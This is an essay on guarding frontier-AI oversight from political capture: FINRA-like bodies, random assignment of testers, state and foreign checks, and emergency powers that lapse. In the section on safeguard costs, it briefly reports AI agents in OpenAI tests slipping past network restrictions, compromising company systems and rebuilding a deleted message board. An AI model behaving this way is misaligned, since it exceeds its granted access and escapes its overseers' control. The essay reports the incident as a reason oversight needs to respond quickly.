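The engineers who check an agency's tests don't have to work for Congress or any other part of government. A president can quickly fire the head of a federal testing centre but can't fire the head of a private one. Private oversight of frontier labs has therefore become more attractive since *Slaughter* ended job protection for most federal commissioners. Several governments can also test the same models, so that the public doesn't have to rely on one official's account.

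### How FINRA works

Most proposals for a private AI overseer copy the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises American stockbrokers. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, meaning a private industry body that writes and enforces binding rules under a government agency's supervision. It says it oversees more than 3,200 firms and 630,000 people.

Most brokers must join the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) to do business, and the industry pays FINRA's costs. FINRA's staff inspect firms and bring cases before in-house hearing officers, who can fine or expel a firm. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must approve FINRA's rules and can rewrite them. A firm can appeal a penalty to the SEC and then to a federal court. FINRA's board has 10 governors from the industry and 12 public governors, who may not have significant business ties to a member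 firm.

Congress has set up similar bodies for futures trading, the electricity grid and horse racing. In each case a federal agency can overrule the private body but doesn't employ the inspectors.

### The AI proposals of 2026

Mark Thomas, a Harvard Law School graduate who has worked at technology start-ups and the White House budget office, proposed a FINRA for AI in April. His *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026) describes how quickly the idea spread. In June, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published a plan for federal oversight, and Google's plan used the FINRA structure.

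On 14 July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a federally supervised standards body, funded mostly by industry, with a board of independent technical experts. Labs would submit models to it up to 30 days before release, at first voluntarily and later as a condition of releasing them in the United States. Google DeepMind would be one of the labs under its supervision. The heads of OpenAI, Microsoft and SpaceX praised the plan.

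Three days later Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar proposal, for a regulator that would report to the SEC. Susie Wiles was reviewing it and Trump had not yet seen it, according to the version of the story in Claims Journal. Labs had complained about the government's improvised restrictions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models that summer. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission already supervises the electricity grid's self-regulatory organisation, although Fortune (2026) called the SEC the only federal agency with explicit power to supervise such organisations.

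The administration then circulated a draft executive order to create such a body, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. Hess wrote on 28 August that the draft had reportedly stalled (*US still pinning down AI approach as plans for self-regulating body reportedly*, 2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had publicly opposed the idea, according to 李's Chinese account of The Information's reporting (*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*). The White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before it took further action.

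Google, OpenAI and Anthropic now plan their own Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they hope to launch by early 2027. It would set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, certify outside auditors, and have no government supervisor (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). The working group has discussed former officials of both parties to lead it, including Trump's AI adviser Sriram Krishnan and Biden's science adviser Arati Prabhakar, though Stan notes that it had not approached everyone on the list.

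Trump's September accord with six companies encouraged them to meet regularly to set standards. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* predicts that Jay Clayton will quietly approve an industry body. Clayton used to chair the SEC, which supervises FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body. The Super Intelligence Force's 120 days end on 12 February 2027, when it may consider whether the government needs formal powers over such a body.

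Bessent's version therefore remains a draft. In the labs' version, the president couldn't veto the authority's rules or reject its board members, but the authority couldn't compel anyone to join or obey it. Its founders would still depend on the government for contracts and export licences, so officials could pressure them in private.

### Thomas's design

Thomas's July proposal focuses more than the others on keeping politicians out. It would bind every company with a model trained using at least 10²⁶ calculations, a threshold that only a handful of models now pass. Foreign companies would have to follow the rules but could not vote on them.

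The board's independent governors would outnumber its industry governors by two or three. The labs would elect the industry governors together instead of getting one seat each, so no company could treat a seat as its own. Suppose the board has 12 independent governors and 10 from industry, as FINRA's does, and one independent seat becomes vacant. A nominating committee with an independent majority proposes a candidate, who needs the votes of at least six of the ten industry governors and six of the eleven remaining independents. A president who had won over every lab would still have to persuade six independents.

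The government supervisor could veto a winning candidate but couldn't install its own. It could still do a lot of damage by vetoing every candidate. If the 12 independent governors served staggered five-year terms, a seat would open every five months. Within 15 months, three seats could be empty, leaving nine independents and ten industry governors. The labs would then have a majority on the board, which would benefit a president whose friends ran most of the labs. Congress could prevent this by letting governors stay until their successors take office.

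Independent governors would need the approval of the independents already on the board, so the first ones must be chosen another way. Thomas suggests that Congress name them in the law or create a selection committee that includes political representatives. Either way, the parties would bargain over the first board, and its members would help choose their successors.

Only the board could remove a governor, and terms would be longer than four years. A governor who refused a White House request would keep the job, a protection no federal AI official can now count on. Congress should probably require a two-thirds vote for removal, since a bare majority might otherwise remove governors who disagreed with it.

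A levy on companies that sell computing power would fund the oversight body, and those companies would pass the cost on to their customers. No lab could then threaten to stop paying, and Congress would not have to approve a budget each year. The supervisor would approve the budget, but the law would set a minimum and maximum levy as a share of spending on computing.

For example, if spending is $200 billion a year and the levy must be between 0.05 and 0.15 percent, the body would receive between $100 million and $300 million. A hostile supervisor could cut its income by at most two-thirds, to $100 million, which is still ten times CAISI's budget. The minimum matters because Thomas expects good AI engineers to cost about $1 million a year each.

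**Rules.** The body's staff would draft the rules and the supervisor would approve them. The supervisor could also request a rule on a particular subject by a deadline and write its own if the response was inadequate. Thomas would limit the supervisor's edits to subjects listed in the law and require it to give reasons, take public comment on its requests and defend itself in court. If the list covered only catastrophic risks, the supervisor could not impose a rule about how chatbots describe the president. The law would also need to set a deadline for the supervisor, which could otherwise block a rule by never answering.

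### What the supervisor could still do

The supervisor could also act against a lab without waiting for the private body. Thomas expects it to save its limited staff for major violations, for which it could suspend a released model or impose a large fine. But a president with a grudge against one lab would need the supervisor to bring only one case. The supervisor would also hear appeals, decide which companies had to join, and sanction the private body.

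Thomas accepts that after *Slaughter* any supervising agency will follow the party in power. He would build the agency from CAISI and keep it in the Commerce Department, which imposed the June export controls. A private board could make a false safety finding harder to obtain, but Commerce could still restrict a model without such a finding unless Congress also limited its export powers. The Pentagon could also still use its supply-chain label.

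Moving oversight outside government also removes some protections that apply only to government. An agency's inspector general can't audit a private company's staff in the same way, and the Freedom of Information Act doesn't normally cover private bodies. The First Amendment restrains officials, so if a private board punished a lab for its politics, the lab might not be able to bring the kind of claim that Anthropic won in California. Under *Vullo*, the lab could sue officials who had pressed the board to act, but it would have to prove that pressure. A law creating the body should therefore directly require safeguards such as access logs, public records and a ban on retaliation.

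### Would the labs control it?

Cohere, a Canadian AI company, has accused the large American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Cohere competes with those labs, but its complaint is reasonable, because an incumbent lab could support an expensive testing rule knowing the expense would hurt smaller competitors more.

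Nguyen and colleagues compared industry funding with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid the agencies that rated their products. They also warned that FINRA's public governors may gradually develop their own interests, which counting seats won't reveal. They would let labs pay for shared testing equipment but would not let industry money influence what counts as safe.

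The obvious alternative, government funding, gives politicians control of the budget. A levy that Congress fixes in law is a better compromise, since neither the president nor a lab can stop it alone. Thomas's two-sided vote on independent governors has a similar advantage, because labs can reject a partisan the president favours and the independents can reject someone too close to the labs. The main risk is that both sides will favour a candidate who will never cause trouble.

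### The constitutional objection

Congress may let private bodies help regulate an industry, but a public official must keep the final say. This rule, called the private nondelegation doctrine, already limits FINRA, the private body that regulates brokerages. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), FINRA had accused Alpine, a Utah brokerage, of violating an earlier order and was trying to expel it through a fast-track hearing. The expulsion would have taken effect before the SEC considered the merits.

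The D.C. Circuit held at a preliminary stage that FINRA probably cannot constitutionally expel a broker before the SEC reviews the decision, because an expelled broker can hardly stay in business (Frazier 2026, *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI*). The court allowed FINRA's hearing to continue.

Under the same reasoning, a private AI body probably couldn't take a lab's main product off the market on its own authority. That limit would protect labs from an unfair board, but it would also give the final decision to an official the president can fire. For example, a federal appeals court struck down the horse-racing body's power to make rules in 2022 because the FTC couldn't change them. About six weeks later, Congress let the FTC change the rules, and the president now controls the FTC.

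Morgan (2026), in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, goes further and argues that FINRA itself is unconstitutional. Morgan is a lawyer at the Washington Legal Foundation, which litigates for free enterprise and has filed a brief making the same argument in *Kielczewski v. SEC*. The Constitution requires the president, a court or a department head to appoint people who wield significant federal power. FINRA's officials enforce securities law, but its board chooses them.

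If the courts agreed, an AI body with similar powers would need politically appointed leaders, and after *Slaughter* the president could probably fire them. Thomas's rules on choosing and removing governors would then be useless.

Hoefer replies in *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd, but it may be our best* that a private body is acceptable if the government properly reviews its decisions. Hoefer, who works for the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, would also make the law expire after five years unless Congress renewed it. Expiry would let Congress remove a body that had become a cartel, but a governing party could also threaten to let the law lapse if the body displeased it.

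A more secure approach is to have the private body test models and publish the results, and leave the power to issue orders with the government. The constitutional argument is much weaker against a body that only runs tests and reports them. The president could not change the results, but could still ignore them.

### How the government took over securities self-regulation

Frazier, writing for the Cato Institute, doubts that a private regulator with broad powers would stay private for long. When Congress gave the stock exchanges a large role in regulating themselves in 1934, the SEC was supposed to intervene rarely. William O. Douglas, who later chaired the SEC, said the government would keep a loaded shotgun "behind the door". Congress extended the arrangement to other brokers, which led to the creation of FINRA's predecessor.

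The exchanges and brokers didn't always police themselves well. In 1975 Congress required SEC approval or review for more of their rules and disciplinary decisions, and gave the SEC more power to change their rules and enforce the law directly. The SEC also applied informal pressure. Frazier describes the SEC as now taking a direct role in oversight rather than holding its power in reserve.

Some of this was justified, because a body that can put a company out of business needs supervision. But the courts demand more government control as the private body becomes more powerful, and that brings back the delays that self-regulation was meant to avoid.

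*Slaughter* makes this history more worrying, because the president now controls the commission that gained this power. FinTech Global's *FINRA loosens grip as deregulation push accelerates* links a recent softening in FINRA's discipline to the SEC's support for White House deregulation. The article is weak evidence because it relies heavily on a company that sells compliance software, but it describes the kind of influence one would expect.

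### Several specialised bodies

Frazier would split the job instead. CISA would oversee a private body that evaluates models for cyberattack risks, and the Department of Health and Human Services would oversee another that evaluates biological risks. CAISI would decide which models count as frontier models and set minimum standards. Competing testers would develop the methods and run the evaluations. Only a federal agency could impose a penalty or stop a release, or an agency would at least have to review such a decision before it took effect. Congress would set deadlines for these reviews and designate a court to hear appeals.

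Suppose an official wants to hold back a lab's model by inventing a hacking risk. Under Frazier's plan, the cyber body's staff would have to produce the false result, and other testers could audit their work. An official at the health department would have no say. Each body would also receive only the information it needed for its task, so a leak from one would reveal less about the lab.

Dividing oversight among several bodies helps against one dishonest official. It helps less against a president, who controls every supervising agency. The commerce secretary would still have a good deal of influence over all the bodies through CAISI's control over the definition of a frontier model. If every body has to approve a release, adding bodies also creates more chances to block it. To avoid that, a lab should need approval only for dangers its model plausibly poses.

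### Competing verifiers

Before *Slaughter*, Dean Ball (2025) proposed a version of private oversight in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. The government would license several private bodies to certify labs. Labs could choose whether to take part, and those that did would gain protection from lawsuits over harm that users caused by misusing their models.

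Ball was then a fellow at the Mercatus Center, the Foundation for American Innovation and Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes this approach. Freedman, Fathom's chief executive and co-founder, argues in *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn’t need one* that *Slaughter* strengthened the case for this approach. Presidents will always influence political choices, such as how much danger the public should accept, but they don't have to control the measurements. Accredited private testers would report what a model can do, and elected officials would decide how to respond.

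Wilf-Townsend (2026), a law professor at Georgetown, supports using private auditors in *How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation*. He points out that officials would deal with them mainly when granting or reviewing licences, not every day. The auditors could also give the public a second expert opinion, which was missing when the government and Anthropic disagreed over Fable 5. He would keep a federal agency in overall charge and leave national security reviews to the government, and he warns that a badly designed private system could be worse than a good public agency.

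Licences give politicians another way to put pressure on testers. Freedman says a tester that loses its independence should lose its accreditation. If the commerce secretary decides when that has happened, a tester whose licence is about to expire may hesitate to give a political opponent's model a good score. Licences should therefore last several years, and the government should have to prove misconduct before withdrawing one early.

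Competition creates a different problem if labs pick their own testers, because strict testers lose customers and their rivals have a reason to be lenient. Wilf-Townsend cites an experiment by Esther Duflo and colleagues in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. The auditors systematically underreported it. When the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them fixed fees from a common fund and monitored their work more closely, the reports became more accurate and the factories cut their pollution.

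Random assignment also protects labs from politicians. Suppose two of five licensed testers would falsify a result to please the president. An official who could choose the tester would always send an opponent's model to one of those two. A random draw would send it to one of them 40 percent of the time. If the law required two testers to agree before a model goes on hold, the chance of drawing both dishonest ones would fall to 10 percent.

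Legislatures have begun to use private auditors. In July Illinois became the first state to require annual independent audits of frontier labs' safety practices, and Connecticut is setting up a trial with state-approved verifiers. A bipartisan draft bill in the US House, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would require outside audits, according to the accounting firm EY. These audits can show whether a lab follows its own safety plan, but an auditor who only examines paperwork can't tell whether the government scored a model correctly.

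### State governments as a check

A president can't fire the state officials who oversee AI labs. California's SB 53 requires the largest labs to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state's emergency services office, usually within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, gives labs 72 hours to report such incidents and creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator.

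These reports could expose selective treatment. If a federal official leaked news of one lab's accident but hid a similar one at a friend's company, California might have reports of both. Its attorney general can also sue a lab that breaks the law, even if the president wants to protect that lab. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi (2026) argues that how California applies its law will affect AI policy elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

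Neither law requires the state to test every new model itself, so state officials can't easily show that a federal score is wrong. State officials also have political interests. Democratic legislatures passed both laws, so a lab whose owner supports Republicans may trust the NSA more than New York. Andrew Bailey was a state attorney general when he demanded that chatbot makers explain their unflattering answers about Trump. Dividing oversight among 50 states gives each official less power to abuse, but it also increases the number of officials who might abuse it.

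Trump has tried to stop states from regulating AI separately. His December 2025 executive order aimed to centralise AI policy in Washington, according to PYMNTS's *Federal AI Strategy Raises Compliance Stakes for Banks and Big Tech* (2025). A good argument for this is that a lab that has to follow many conflicting rules may spend more on lawyers than on safety. But an executive order can't repeal a state law. That takes an act of Congress or a court ruling.

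In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws without creating a new federal regulator, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*. Existing federal agencies, which all answer to the president, would then do most of the oversight. Congress could set one national safety standard and still let states receive incident reports, protect whistleblowers and sue labs that break the federal rules. Companies would then have one set of requirements, which states could enforce as well as the president.

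### Foreign testers

Foreign governments have even less reason to fear an American president's power to fire people. The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce its rules on frontier models since 2 August 2026. Martino Lena (2026) reports in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’* that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the labs. Lena adds that the office still relies partly on the labs' own definitions of safety, which makes it hard to compare results across companies.

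Foreign testing is least dependable as a check on the US government when the government has already restricted a model. During the 18 days of export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the British institute would have needed the Commerce Department's permission to test whether the department's decision was justified. An exemption for named foreign testers would fix this, though American officials might reasonably object to sharing a model's most dangerous abilities.

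Foreign governments may also stay quiet for diplomatic reasons, especially if they want a trade deal or access to American models. Google's June plan would eventually have each country test its own companies' models and accept other countries' approvals. That would save labs from repeating the same test in a dozen countries, but nobody abroad would check the American results.

### An example: two scores for one model

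Suppose a federal body has published a 400-task test of hacking skill, and any model that completes more than 60 percent of the tasks goes on hold. The body reports that a lab's new model completed 272 tasks, or 68 percent. The lab, whose founder supports the opposition, says its own tests gave a much lower figure.

A random draw assigns a private tester to the case. The tester uses 400 new tasks of the same difficulty, and the model completes 212 of them, or 53 percent. Each score has a margin of error of about five points. Luck alone would produce a gap of at least 15 points less than once in 10,000 comparisons, so the two teams must have done something differently.

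The private tester shouldn't announce that the model is safe just because its own score was low, since a weak team often gets a low score by not knowing how to bring out a model's full abilities. The tester reads the federal transcripts and finds that officials gave the model three attempts at each task and counted the task as a success if any attempt worked, although the published method allows only one attempt. When the tester repeats its own test with three attempts, the score rises to 69 percent, which explains the difference. The transcripts for two rival models show one attempt at each task.

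Officials might answer that real hackers try more than once. They could be right, but then the body should change the method for everyone and retest the rivals. Until it does, the lab's model should be classed as below the threshold, like any other model that scores 53. The private tester can't tell whether the mistake was deliberate, but it has identified a specific departure from the rules that a judge can ask about.

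The law would have to say what happens next, or officials could ignore the second score. It could keep the model on hold for up to 14 days while a judge compared the two sets of records, then release it unless the federal body justified the extra attempts.

The lab would have several possible testers today, each with a different weakness.

| Second tester | Who can replace its head | Main obstacle |
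|---|---|---|
| A company the lab hires | Its own board or owners | The public may distrust a score the lab paid for |
| California | State officials | The state relies mainly on labs' own reports |
| British AI Security Institute | British ministers | Export controls could end its access |
| EU AI Office | The European Commission | Its powers mainly cover models on the European market |

The secrecy of the current federal tests would also hinder any of these bodies. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the White House shares its framework only with a select group of companies. A second tester could still get a result of 53 percent, but it wouldn't know how many attempts the government was supposed to allow.

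## How safeguards fail together, and what adding them costs

A second tester can expose a false score only if the official responsible for that score cannot remove the tester. Other safeguards depend on the same condition. A law might give an AI overseer a bipartisan board, an inspector general, a whistleblower office and a privacy board, but these could all fail at once. In early 2025, Trump removed people from bodies of all four kinds in less than a month.

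### One cause, several failures

When one event disables several safeguards at once, engineers call it a common-cause failure. At the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011, a single tsunami knocked out nearly all the emergency generators, so having many did not help.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI law contains five safeguards and each fails to stop 30 percent of attempts at abuse. If they fail independently, all five fail together in 0.3⁵ of cases, or about 0.24 percent. If there is also a 20 percent chance that a president dismisses or intimidates everyone responsible for the safeguards, the chance that all five fail rises to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.0024, or about 20 percent.

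| Change to the design | Chance that every safeguard fails |
|---|---|
| No change | 20.2% |
| Add five more safeguards of the same kind | 20.0% |
| Cut each safeguard's own failure rate to 10% | 20.0% |
| Put one of the five beyond the president's reach | 6.2% |
| Put two of the five beyond the president's reach | 2.0% |

Adding or improving safeguards barely helps while one person can disable them all. Nobody knows the true value of the 20 percent. Past experience can mislead, because anyone who studied these safeguards under presidents who left them alone would measure the 30 percent and miss the larger risk.

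Congress built many agencies with this weakness. Brian Feinstein, Jody Freeman and Sharon Jacobs searched the laws on every executive department and nine major independent agencies for features that help an agency resist a president, such as funding arrangements and personnel rules. According to Notice & Comment's *Ad Law Reading Room*, they found that Congress tended to use fewer of these features where an agency's leaders already had protection from removal. *Slaughter* took that protection away, so the agencies that once looked most independent may now be among the least independent.

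### How much the law achieves in practice

*The Formal Independence of Regulators* (Gilardi, 2005) scored the legal independence of 106 regulators in 17 Western European countries, using questionnaires that the regulators' officials filled in. The regulators covered seven fields, from telecoms to food safety. The index runs from 0 to 1 and averages five parts: the position of the agency's head, the position of its board, its relations with government and parliament, its control over money and staff, and its powers. On dismissal, for example, a head the government can fire at will scores 0, and one it can fire only for reasons unrelated to policy scores 0.67. About a fifth of the regulators scored 0 overall because they were ministries. The highest score was 0.83.

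Utility regulators scored about twice as high for independence, on average, as regulators of food safety, medicines and the environment. Gilardi argues that this is because governments give up control when they need private investors to trust them. Testing AI models for danger is more like regulating food safety than setting electricity prices, so governments may see less to gain from an independent tester.

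Hanretty and Koop (2012), in *Shall the law set them free?*, tested whether legal independence works by tracing 321 chief executives of 87 agencies in the same countries. They looked for two signs of political control: new chief executives arriving within six months of a change of government, and high turnover in general.

The raw correlation between agencies' legal and actual independence was almost zero, at 0.03. A link appeared after adjusting for the rule of law and the number of parties or institutions that could block government decisions. An agency with a legal score one standard deviation higher was then about 0.2 points more independent in practice, on a scale from roughly −2 to 1.9. A similar increase in the rule of law, about the gap between Spain and the United Kingdom, made about twice as much difference. To make its financial regulator as independent as Germany's, Greece would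 have had to match Norway's rule of law and also give the regulator the third-strongest legal protection in the sample.

Even this modest effect is uncertain. When Hanretty and Koop counted changes of chief executive within nine or 12 months of a new government, the result for legal independence was no longer statistically significant. They also found little sign that chief executives who had served 12 years or more were simply obedient.

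*The independence of regulatory authorities* (Gilardi and Maggetti, 2010) describes a study of 16 regulators that assessed their independence in practice from evidence such as contacts with politicians and influence over budgets. Legal independence explained about 5 percent of the variation in actual independence. Germany's financial regulator was more independent in practice than on paper, and Sweden's was less. Sixteen agencies are too few to rule out a moderate effect of legal independence, but the result gives no reason to expect a large one.

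Politicians may weaken the link by appointing their own people. *The Politicization of Regulatory Agencies* (Ennser-Jedenastik, 2015) examined about 700 senior appointments at more than 100 agencies in 16 Western European countries between 1996 and 2013. In the fifth of agencies with the least legal independence, 14 percent of appointees had ties to a governing party, compared with 35 percent in the most independent fifth. The pattern remained after adjusting for country, agency size and other differences. A party tie doesn't make someone obedient, but ministers who can't give an agency orders evidently have more reason to care who runs it.

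Ennser-Jedenastik also found that strong legal independence protected agency heads with ties to the opposition from early removal. A law that makes officials hard to fire therefore needs an equally strong rule about who may choose them.

### The order of events in Poland

In October 2015 the Law and Justice party won 235 of the 460 seats in the Sejm, the lower house of Poland's parliament. The president, Andrzej Duda, was an ally. The party lacked the two-thirds majority needed to change the constitution, so it used ordinary laws. It started with the Constitutional Tribunal, the court that could strike those laws down.

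The new majority had a grievance because the outgoing Sejm, just before the election, had chosen five judges for the 15-member Tribunal, two of them for seats that would open only after the new Sejm had met. Duda refused to swear in any of the five. The new Sejm chose five others, and Duda swore in four of them overnight, hours before the Tribunal ruled that three of the original choices were valid.

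Parliament then required 13 judges to hear the most important cases and a two-thirds majority to decide them. The Tribunal's president recognised only 12 judges, so a rule that might have been a safeguard elsewhere would have stopped the Tribunal from deciding those cases. When the Tribunal struck the rule down in March 2016, the government refused to publish the judgment. That December an ally of the party became the Tribunal's president and seated the three disputed judges.

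| When | What the governing party did | What it disabled |
|---|---|---|
| December 2015 to December 2016 | Filled disputed seats on the Tribunal and changed its rules | Review of the laws that followed |
| January 2016 | Let a minister choose the heads of public television and radio, and ended open competitions for senior civil service jobs | Critical coverage on public channels, and job security for officials who might object |
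| March 2016 | Made the justice minister chief prosecutor as well | Prosecutors' independence from the government |
| December 2017 to March 2018 | Let the Sejm choose most members of the council that nominates judges | Judges' say over who joined the courts |
| July 2018 | Cut the Supreme Court's retirement age from 70 to 65 | More than a third of that court's judges |

The Law and Justice party's attack on Poland's Supreme Court failed. The party had no way to replace the judges on the EU's Court of Justice. In October 2018 that court ordered Poland to let the retired judges return, and they went back to work.

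The ombudsman, Adam Bodnar, also stayed in office longer than the party wanted. His term ended in 2020, but both houses of parliament had to approve a successor, and the Senate, which the opposition had won control of in 2019, rejected the party's candidates. In April 2021 the Tribunal ruled that he had to leave within three months. Law and Justice could use the Tribunal to remove him, but because of the Senate's veto it still had to accept a successor whom the opposition supported.

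Law and Justice lost its majority in October 2023, and Donald Tusk's coalition took office that December. The new government quickly took back what ministers controlled. Within a week it dismissed the heads of public television and radio, using company law because Law and Justice's allies still controlled the official appointing body. Some human rights lawyers who had criticised the earlier takeover doubted that the dismissals were legal either.

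The courts were much harder to restore. In 2024 parliament passed bills to reform the Tribunal and the judicial council, but Duda sent them to the Tribunal instead of signing them. Karol Nawrocki, who succeeded him in August 2025, also had Law and Justice's backing. At the end of 2025, two years after the change of government, the Tribunal still consisted entirely of judges chosen by a Law and Justice majority.

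An American president could not easily copy the first step, because federal judges serve for life. The later steps are easier to imagine in the United States, where the president can already replace the prosecutors and the board that hears fired employees' appeals. In *Reversing delegation*, Thatcher (2022) uses "de-delegation" to mean elected governments reducing an independent body's powers or tightening their control over it. De-delegation can be a legitimate response to a body that performs badly, so a law can't simply forbid it.

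### Why appointment and removal should be in different hands

*Guarantor Institutions* (Khaitan, 2021) suggests why such rules need special protection. A government will keep public order without being forced to, because it wants order and commands the police. But when a rule protects the opposition, the people with the most power to enforce it gain from breaking it. Letting the opposition enforce it would only reverse the bias, and if the two sides enforced it together, they might shut out everyone else.

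Khaitan, a constitutional scholar, supports "guarantor institutions", which are specialised bodies, such as election commissions, that enforce a constitutional rule from outside the usual branches of government. The constitution should protect the body as well as the rule, because otherwise a hostile majority can leave the rule in place and abolish the body that enforces it.

Most of an AI overseer's work doesn't need that much protection. A new majority may reasonably want a stricter or looser danger threshold. But every governing party has a reason to weaken the ban on using the overseer against opponents. The people who read the access logs and investigate complaints therefore need more protection from the majority than the people who set the threshold.

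If the same majority appoints and removes overseers, it can choose loyalists and then punish any who stop being loyal. If removal requires someone else's consent, the majority may still choose a partisan, but that person can later refuse an improper request and keep the job. Kevin Warsh could raise interest rates against Trump's wishes partly because the president can't freely fire the Federal Reserve's leaders.

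Dividing appointments among several institutions helps only if different people control them. In South Korea, the president, the legislature and the supreme court each choose three of the election commission's nine members (Tushnet 2021, *Institutions for Protecting Constitutional Democracy*). A party that held the presidency and dominated the legislature could fill six of those seats. Sri Lanka tried using a separate council to choose the members of its watchdogs, but Khaitan notes that the council was short-lived.

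Protection can also go too far, since an investigator whom nobody can remove may pursue a grudge. In *Institutions Protecting Democracy*, Tushnet (2018) used a South African corruption inquiry to argue that such bodies need some accountability to politicians as well as independence from them. In a later book, Tushnet warned that these bodies sometimes undermine democracy themselves.

### What more safeguards cost

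Any approval requirement that can block an abusive order can also block a justified one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that five bodies must agree before an overseer can take a dangerous model offline, and each independently refuses 10 percent of justified requests. All five would approve only 59 percent of justified requests (0.9⁵), so the overseer would fail to act on the other 41 percent. If the bodies review requests one after another and each takes two days, approval takes ten days.

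Ten days can be too long. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts how AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and security tests got past network restrictions between May and July 2026. They compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Engineers noticed some of the traffic in May but did not understand its significance until an audit in July. After OpenAI wiped a message board the agents had set up, the agents built a new one within days of the tests restarting.

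Some of the delay is avoidable. Mehta proposes that government and outside experts agree in advance on responses, such as cutting a model off from networks, for each kind of danger. Controls would also tighten as soon as a model crossed a declared threshold. Officials would still need judgment for dangers nobody had foreseen, but they wouldn't have to negotiate responses to routine ones.

Responsibility also becomes less clear as more people take part in a decision. If a board votes on a tester's score after advice from the NSA, each can blame the others when the decision goes wrong. Rosenbacke and colleagues want one named person to own each important decision, with a written record made before the decision of who objected and how the owner replied. This could work for an AI overseer if the objectors' names stayed confidential, since a president might otherwise use the record to choose whom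 to fire.

Deadlock is another drawback, as the FEC's backlog shows, and independence also means voters can't remove the people who decide. It is hard to measure whether voters get better decisions in exchange. *Political Independence, Accountability, and the Quality of Regulatory Decision-Making* (2016) compares competition authorities in 30 OECD countries. Those with more legal independence did better work, while formal accountability to politicians brought no improvement. However, competition authorities mostly deal with mergers and cartels, and seldom have to act within hours.

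### The case for one accountable official

A much simpler arrangement would give the whole job to one cabinet secretary, whom the president could dismiss and who would have to publish every order. The secretary could act in an afternoon. If a dangerous model got out or a harmless one was removed, everyone would know whom to blame. A new president could replace a bad secretary immediately, whereas in Poland the old Tribunal remained after voters changed the government.

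Honest officials also obey all the extra procedures, while a president willing to break the law may ignore them, as Trump did when he fired the inspectors general without notice. Good political habits may therefore matter more than complicated laws. Britain's AI Security Institute works under a minister, yet it is much better funded than CAISI. In Ennser-Jedenastik's data, Denmark and Finland made no partisan appointments.

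Central direction can also make rules more consistent. *The Sad Myth of Independent Agencies*, from the free-market think tank AEI, argues that independent agencies have often been poor at economic analysis and that White House review may improve their decisions. But AEI's *Responding to the Erosion of Independent Regulation* warns that closer White House control may tie rules to changing political priorities, making them harder for businesses to predict.

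The case for one accountable official, like the Supreme Court's argument for presidential control, is much stronger for public decisions, such as taking a model offline, than for secret ones, such as searching users' records. These searches are also rarely so urgent that waiting for a second signature would be dangerous. An overseer could therefore have heavy safeguards on access to records and still act quickly against a model.

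### Testing an emergency power that lapses

Speed and protection conflict most when officials want to take a model offline. One compromise would let the overseer's director order this immediately for up to 30 days, but the order would end after seven days unless a second body confirmed it.

Suppose a director issues a partisan order against a lab. With no second body, the model is offline for 30 days. If an independent body rejects 80 percent of such orders, the average time offline falls to 11.6 days. If the president controls that body and it rejects only 10 percent, the average is 27.7 days, so the safeguard achieves little. These figures are also illustrative, but they show that the choice of second body matters more than whether the deadline is six days or eight.

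Whether a power continues or lapses by default also matters. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, a president can declare an emergency and renew it every year. Congress can end it only by passing a resolution that the president may veto. In 2019 both houses voted to end Trump's emergency on the Mexican border, and he vetoed the resolution. If the law had ended the emergency unless both houses approved it, he would have needed their votes to continue.

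France has such a rule, under which the government can declare a state of emergency for 12 days and only parliament can extend it. After the terrorist attacks of November 2015, the National Assembly approved an extension by 551 votes to 6, and parliament kept renewing the emergency until late 2017. Within weeks of the first vote, the authorities used the emergency powers to put about two dozen climate activists under house arrest during the Paris climate summit. The deputies had confirmed that France was in danger but had not voted on the house arrests. An AI law should therefore require each order against a model to be confirmed separately, based on that model's test results.

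Congress would be a poor choice to confirm individual orders. It would have to pass a law each time, because the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress can't override an executive decision without giving the president a chance to veto. Members of the president's party might also confirm whatever he asked. A board inside the executive branch could move faster, but after *Slaughter* the president could probably fire its members. Judges tend to defer to the executive on national security, but they are harder to replace.

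At present, firing members of a watchdog can free the president from its scrutiny. Under this design, the president's own emergency orders would expire after a week if the second body had no quorum, so the White House would have a reason to keep it staffed. The drawback is that a truly dangerous model might also come back online when an order expired. A law could reduce that risk by naming a court to step in whenever the second body can't meet.

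If an opposition campaign relied on the model to answer voters or check its finances, even seven days offline just before an election could do it serious harm. The second body could hear those cases within 48 hours, but that may not be enough time to repeat the tests.

The rule also gives the second body nothing to review when the director fails to act, for example by leaving online a dangerous model released by a friend of the president. To fix this, Congress would have to let that body open a case itself when a model crosses the published danger threshold.
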